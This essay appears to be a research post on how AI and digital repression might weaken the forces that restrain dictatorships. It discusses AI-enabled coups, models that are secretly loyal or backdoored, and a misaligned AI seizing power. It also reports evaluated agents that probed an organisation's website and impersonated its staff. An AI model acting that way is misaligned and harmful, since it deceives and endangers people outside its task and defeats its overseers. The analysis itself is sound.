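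One index of state control over the internet and social media, covering 2000 to 2018, is based on experts' assessments of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing foreign platforms with ones the state controls. North Korea, Turkmenistan and Tunisia before its revolution score near the top. The index barely covers cameras or face recognition, so it is only indirect evidence on AI surveillance.

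A higher score on the index does seem to predict less protest. When a dictatorship's score rose by one point, which is slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of having any protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points. This is a fairly small effect, since the average chance was 58 per cent. The number of protests also fell, by roughly 6 to 10 per cent. After a disputed election in 2013, Cambodia's government blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés and created a "Cyber War Team". The number of protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, though the government had also used brute force.

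The evidence on survival is weaker. Frantz and colleagues first compared regimes with one another. Regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7 per cent. If digital repression caused that difference, a one-point increase would raise a regime's average life from about 27 years to about 42. But regimes that are strong for other reasons, such as oil money or a disciplined party, may also be better at controlling the internet. The result was also not statistically significant under two other common methods.

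They then compared each regime with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as these. When a regime increased its digital repression, its risk of collapse hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be chance. But they could have missed a moderate effect, because there were only 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017 and most regimes did not change their methods dramatically in those years.

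Digital repression could also reduce protest without making regimes last longer, because a government that faces fewer protests can still fall to one that grows too large to stop, or to a coup that street cameras would not detect.

Seventeen years of data also cannot show whether any regime has become close to permanent. A regime with the average risk of 3.7 per cent a year has a 53 per cent chance of surviving 17 years. At a risk of 0.07 per cent a year, which would give it an even chance of lasting a thousand years, that rises to 99 per cent. A regime that has survived so far could easily have either level of risk.

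## Would the causes of restraint survive more capable AI?

The dictatorships that researchers can study all depended on human labour. Workers produced what the state taxed, officers read the alerts, and officials carried out orders or avoided doing so. Public anger, commercial complaints and elite fears could lead to restraint because the people behind them could withhold something the ruler needed. If AI did their work, the same pressure might no longer lead to restraint.

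### What people can withhold

Public pressure works because unrest does damage and enforcement relies on people. In 2022, workers who climbed the fences of a locked-down iPhone factory put exports at risk, and Kazan relied on bus conductors to check vaccine codes. Jia's account of China's privacy laws also depends on ruling by force being hard. If it became easier, the party would gain less from protecting people from data thieves.

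Commercial pressure works because the state needs firms, and firms need customers. Russian airlines objected to vaccine codes because passengers without one would stop buying tickets. China's industry ministry could not put Green Dam on new computers without the manufacturers' help.

Elite pressure works because guards and officials can refuse or change sides. Beria's colleagues could remove him because army officers agreed to arrest him. Chinese county officials can hide a protest from Beijing or decline to crush it. Beijing limits what they do with surveillance partly because it cannot govern without them.

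### Income that does not come from workers

Countries that depend on oil or minerals often do less for ordinary people than countries with more varied economies, because the government gets its money whether or not its citizens are educated, healthy or content. Economists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect AI to have the same effect on a larger scale. Firms and governments now invest in people because people make and buy what firms sell. Once the money comes from AI, spending on schools and wages brings no return, and powerful people lose their main reason to pay for them.

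The argument assumes that AI can do most or all human work, which is how Drago defined AGI on the Limitless Podcast. It also assumes that a few people control the AI. Drago added that the new incentives would not guarantee neglect. A ruler might still look after people out of conviction or habit.

Drago and Laine mainly discuss jobs and welfare, but their argument also applies to surveillance. Suppose a country's workers and machines together produce 100 a year, and the machines stop without the workers. A month-long general strike reduces output by about 8. Now suppose AI raises annual output to 300, workers produce only 9 of that, and the machines no longer need them. The same strike reduces output by 0.75. The country is three times as rich, but a strike does less than a tenth of the damage, so a ruler has much less reason to drop a surveillance measure that workers hate.

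This result depends on the machines running without any human help. If 500 engineers still kept the power stations going, a strike by them could stop everything. Iran shows how much a few workers can matter. The Shah's oil income made him less dependent on taxpayers than most rulers, but strikes by oil workers cut off much of it in late 1978. In February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the government he had left behind fell. Workers may therefore keep much of their power until automation is almost complete, though fewer and fewer of them would hold it.

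### Influence that drains away

Public influence could also fade without any ruler planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because people make deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems could not run without human work and thought. A firm or agency that replaces people with AI gains an advantage over those that do not, so competition spreads the change. Changes in one area also speed up changes in others. For example, firms that earn their money from AI can spend it on influencing the law, and a state that depends less on people's taxes has less reason to resist them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way without any single great advance in AI, and might never get it back.

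This might happen on the websites where Chinese counties collect complaints. A county might first let a language model draft replies, then let it write the summaries that staff now send to the county's leaders, and later let it decide which complaints the leaders see. Each step would save money. Eventually, a resident who hinted at a protest might get a polite answer within seconds, and no official would be alarmed.

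*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. An autocrat would be losing influence too, and so could decide to interrupt that progress. A leader who found that nobody in the county offices could explain a decision might order officials to resume the work. A ruling party can also forbid its own agencies to compete in this way, though it has less control over competition with foreign states.

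### Guards who always obey

Anyone who wants to seize or keep power by force has always needed many people to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could remove that need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The head of an AI company could build military robots that pass every security test but secretly obey the company's leader. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest AI to themselves and use it to plan strategy, hack rivals and design weapons until they were powerful enough for a coup.

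These scenarios require AI that can do the work of soldiers, officials or weapons designers and that does what its controller wants. They also require organisations to put that AI in charge. Davidson and colleagues worry about democracies too, but an autocrat would face fewer obstacles. A democracy could require AI soldiers to obey the law instead of one person, but an autocrat has no reason to want that rule.

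A ruler who relies on many people to carry out a crackdown is more likely to face a refusal. Suppose a crackdown needs 100 commanders, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 87 per cent, and one refusal may encourage others. If a single AI system with the same 2 per cent chance of refusing commands all 100 units, there is a 98 per cent chance that no unit refuses. In the other 2 per cent of cases, all the units refuse together, and the ruler has no others to send against them.

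### Whom the ruler has to trust

A ruler who replaces human guards with AI still faces the guardianship dilemma, because the ruler has to trust the AI and the people who built it. Colleagues notice a general's ambition over a career, but a loyalty that an engineer has secretly trained into a model may go unnoticed, especially if the model performs perfectly until it acts on that loyalty.

The AI might also pursue its own goals. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power from them, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time.

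Evidence from 2026 suggests that this trust would be risky. Epoch AI's *Publications*, the research group's list of its work, includes an incident report about an outside evaluation of AI alignment that October. On three occasions, agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses or impersonated its staff. They reached no private data, and evaluators may put agents in unusual situations to see what they do, but these agents affected an organisation outside the test. An army of such agents would need far better containment.

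Chinese developers can already make models follow the party's line in conversation. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it avoided questions about Xi Jinping and the events of 4 June 1989. But training a chatbot to avoid known topics is much easier than being sure that an armed agent will stay loyal in a situation nobody has tested.

A cautious ruler could buy from several suppliers and have their systems monitor one another, much as China's leaders keep several security agencies in competition. That would help against one disloyal engineer, but it would help less if all the systems had learned the same flaw from similar training data.

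These risks may not stop a ruler from switching to AI guards, because human guards are dangerous too. Suppose human guards have a 2 per cent chance of overthrowing the ruler each year, and AI guards a 1 per cent chance. Switching would double the average time before a coup from 50 years to 100, but the annual risk would still be about 14 times too high for an even chance of lasting a thousand years. The trust problem is therefore more likely to keep a regime from becoming permanent than to stop a ruler from trying to build one.

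### Rivals abroad and at home

Even a regime with perfectly loyal AI would face other states, some with much more computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 36,000 to 141,000). The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

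The comparison of the two sites does not measure the whole gap between the countries, and China has chips besides Huawei's. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Still, if computing power matters as much in war as Amodei thinks, China is not close to being able to ignore its rivals. The gap protects people inside China much less, because watching them takes far less computing power than defeating the United States.

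Provincial governments, companies and dissidents might also run their own copies of strong AI models if anyone can download them. But Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, reports a warning from China's Ministry of State Security that networks able to mass-produce persuasive, human-sounding text could threaten the party's hold on power.

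Wider access to capable AI would probably help the ruler's rivals within the state more than it would help dissidents. An activist with a good model could write better leaflets or work out which streets the cameras cover, but would not have the police's files or the power to arrest anyone. A provincial leader or a security agency already has data, money and armed staff. A strong model could help them compete with the ruler, so the ruler has one reason to limit the best models to a small circle.

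### The years of transition

Replacing people takes time, and the old causes of restraint still apply until the replacement is complete. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of an employee when tested on its own staff's work. That gap may close soon, since Epoch also estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. But even with capable software, a regime would still have to build robots or drones, connect them to command systems, and find out whether they work.

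The transition could even be more dangerous for a ruler than the period before it. Officers who see that machines will replace them have a reason to refuse orders or rebel while they still can. They would have little reason to believe a promise to keep them on.

For years the Chinese army's newspaper has told readers that AI cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the army may no longer be able to keep that promise. A ruler who wanted to replace commanders with AI would meet the least resistance by doing it slowly and describing each step as modernisation. Automating one drone unit threatens few careers, and by the time officers see the pattern, they may command too few forces to stop it.

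### What language models do for Chinese police

In published accounts of policing in China in 2025 and 2026, language models help officers more than they replace them. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes police exploring DeepSeek's model for surveillance, data analysis and report writing. *China is building the world's largest AI-powered surveillance system*, in the trade magazine Security Today, describes Hikvision and Huawei cameras with built-in language models that can flag a gathering crowd. Police in the city of Datong issued a tender for cameras that identify a person's sex, posture and clothing.

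Police researchers also use AI to process material that would take people too long to read. Zhang Tong reports in *How Chinese police infiltrated and monitored the dark web* (2026) that researchers linked to law enforcement collected data from hidden websites and built tools to classify illegal and sensitive content. Ryan and colleagues found evidence in purchasing documents, company filings and job advertisements that the state was using language models to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads.

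Some plans go further. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that alerts the police as an incident begins to develop, and reviews the recordings of any incident it misses in order to improve. Other institutions have proposed feeding models data from street cameras, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Albee Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and "core motivation".

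Patents and sales stands show what people hope to build or sell, and official claims of success are not much better evidence of what the technology can do. In *AI-empowered safety*, an article for the state magazine Beijing Review, Ji (2026) calls AI a main reason for growing safety in China, where criminal cases fell by 12.8 per cent in 2025. The number could have fallen for many other reasons, including changes in how the police record crime, and it does not measure control of political opponents.

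AI appears to be strengthening Beijing's control of local officials without yet removing its need for them. *The Future of China's AI-Driven Internal Security*, a RAND report (Mei and Rinaldi, 2026), describes the adoption of AI as a workaround for a fragmented security bureaucracy that Xi has not unified. AI gives Beijing a better view of what its agencies are doing without reorganising them, but may create new weaknesses.

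AI could also let the state enforce laws that it never had enough people to enforce. China's law on ethnic unity, in force since mid-2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of instruction in schools and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *The Role of AI in Enforcing China's Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI could realistically supply the labour to enforce a law this broad. Until now, a shortage of officials has protected many private conversations without anyone choosing restraint. AI could end that protection even if every cause of restraint stayed as strong as before.

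### Cheaper checks and quieter mistakes

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. It falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

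Suppose a surveillance system flagged 1 per cent of China's 1.4 billion people, and an officer needed a day to look into each name. Checking all 14 million would occupy about 64,000 officers for a year. If a language model could read each file for a dollar, reading them all would cost $14 million. A year later, the cost would fall to about $1.1 million at Roodman and Bye's average rate of price decline, or to $3 million at the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year. Either would be far less than the cost of employing the officers.

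China's shortage of chips would not prevent this either. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by the end of March 2026. If the police had 1 per cent of them, and each chip could process 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, the police could read about 1,900 tokens, or roughly 1,400 words, a day for every person in the country. That is too little to follow everybody all the time, but enough to skim most people's messages and read a few people's closely.

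The cost of reaching a given test score with AI is an imperfect guide to the cost of police work. A model that answers physics questions cheaply may still misjudge a joke between friends. Someone also has to collect the messages, and the officers who act on the results cost as much as before.

Automated checks could weaken public pressure long before AI replaces workers. Governments tended to give way when a measure visibly burdened many people. If a model silently checks 14 million alerts and officers visit only 100,000 homes, the state can watch more people while disturbing fewer.

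Commercial pressure would weaken in the same way. Shops and airlines object when checks keep customers out, so they would have little reason to object to a system that nobody notices. Pressure from elites might weaken less, because ministers have more to fear from hidden surveillance than from a code on a phone, though hidden surveillance is also harder to detect.

### Signs that the causes are weakening or holding

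Some of these changes would be visible from outside before a regime became anything like permanent.

| What to watch | Sign that the old causes hold | Sign that they are weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Large strikes | The centre changes policy to end them | Major industries keep running without the strikers |
| State income | It falls when wages and household spending fall | It grows while wages shrink as a share of the economy |
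| Police decisions | An officer must approve a detention or travel ban | Software imposes penalties and officers only hear appeals |
| Armed force | Units need crews who could refuse an order | A few people can command many armed machines |
| Leaders' protection | Several agencies and suppliers check one another | One small group controls the main platform and its logs |
| Access to strong models | Provinces, firms and the public can run them | Only the centre can |
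| Measures that burden many people | Protest still gets them withdrawn | They return, and complaints no longer matter |

China's government raises far more from value-added tax than from personal income tax. Because value-added tax falls on spending, the government still depends on households with money to spend. The share of the economy that goes to wages would be a better guide to that dependence than the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

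The rules on police decisions may give the earliest warning. For now, people make the crucial decisions, and a regulation that changed this would probably be public. But the practice could change without a new regulation if officers approved hundreds of AI recommendations an hour and never rejected any. Rejection rates would reveal this, but police forces have little reason to publish them.

The most important signs of whether elites can still put pressure on a ruler are the hardest to see. Outsiders can count drones on parade, but they can't tell who holds the codes or whether a general could stop the drones. Purchasing notices help a little, since they would reveal a shift from several suppliers to one. A purge of senior officers just before a large order of autonomous weapons would be a worse sign than either event alone, because it would suggest that the ruler expected resistance and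 wanted to remove those who could still offer it.
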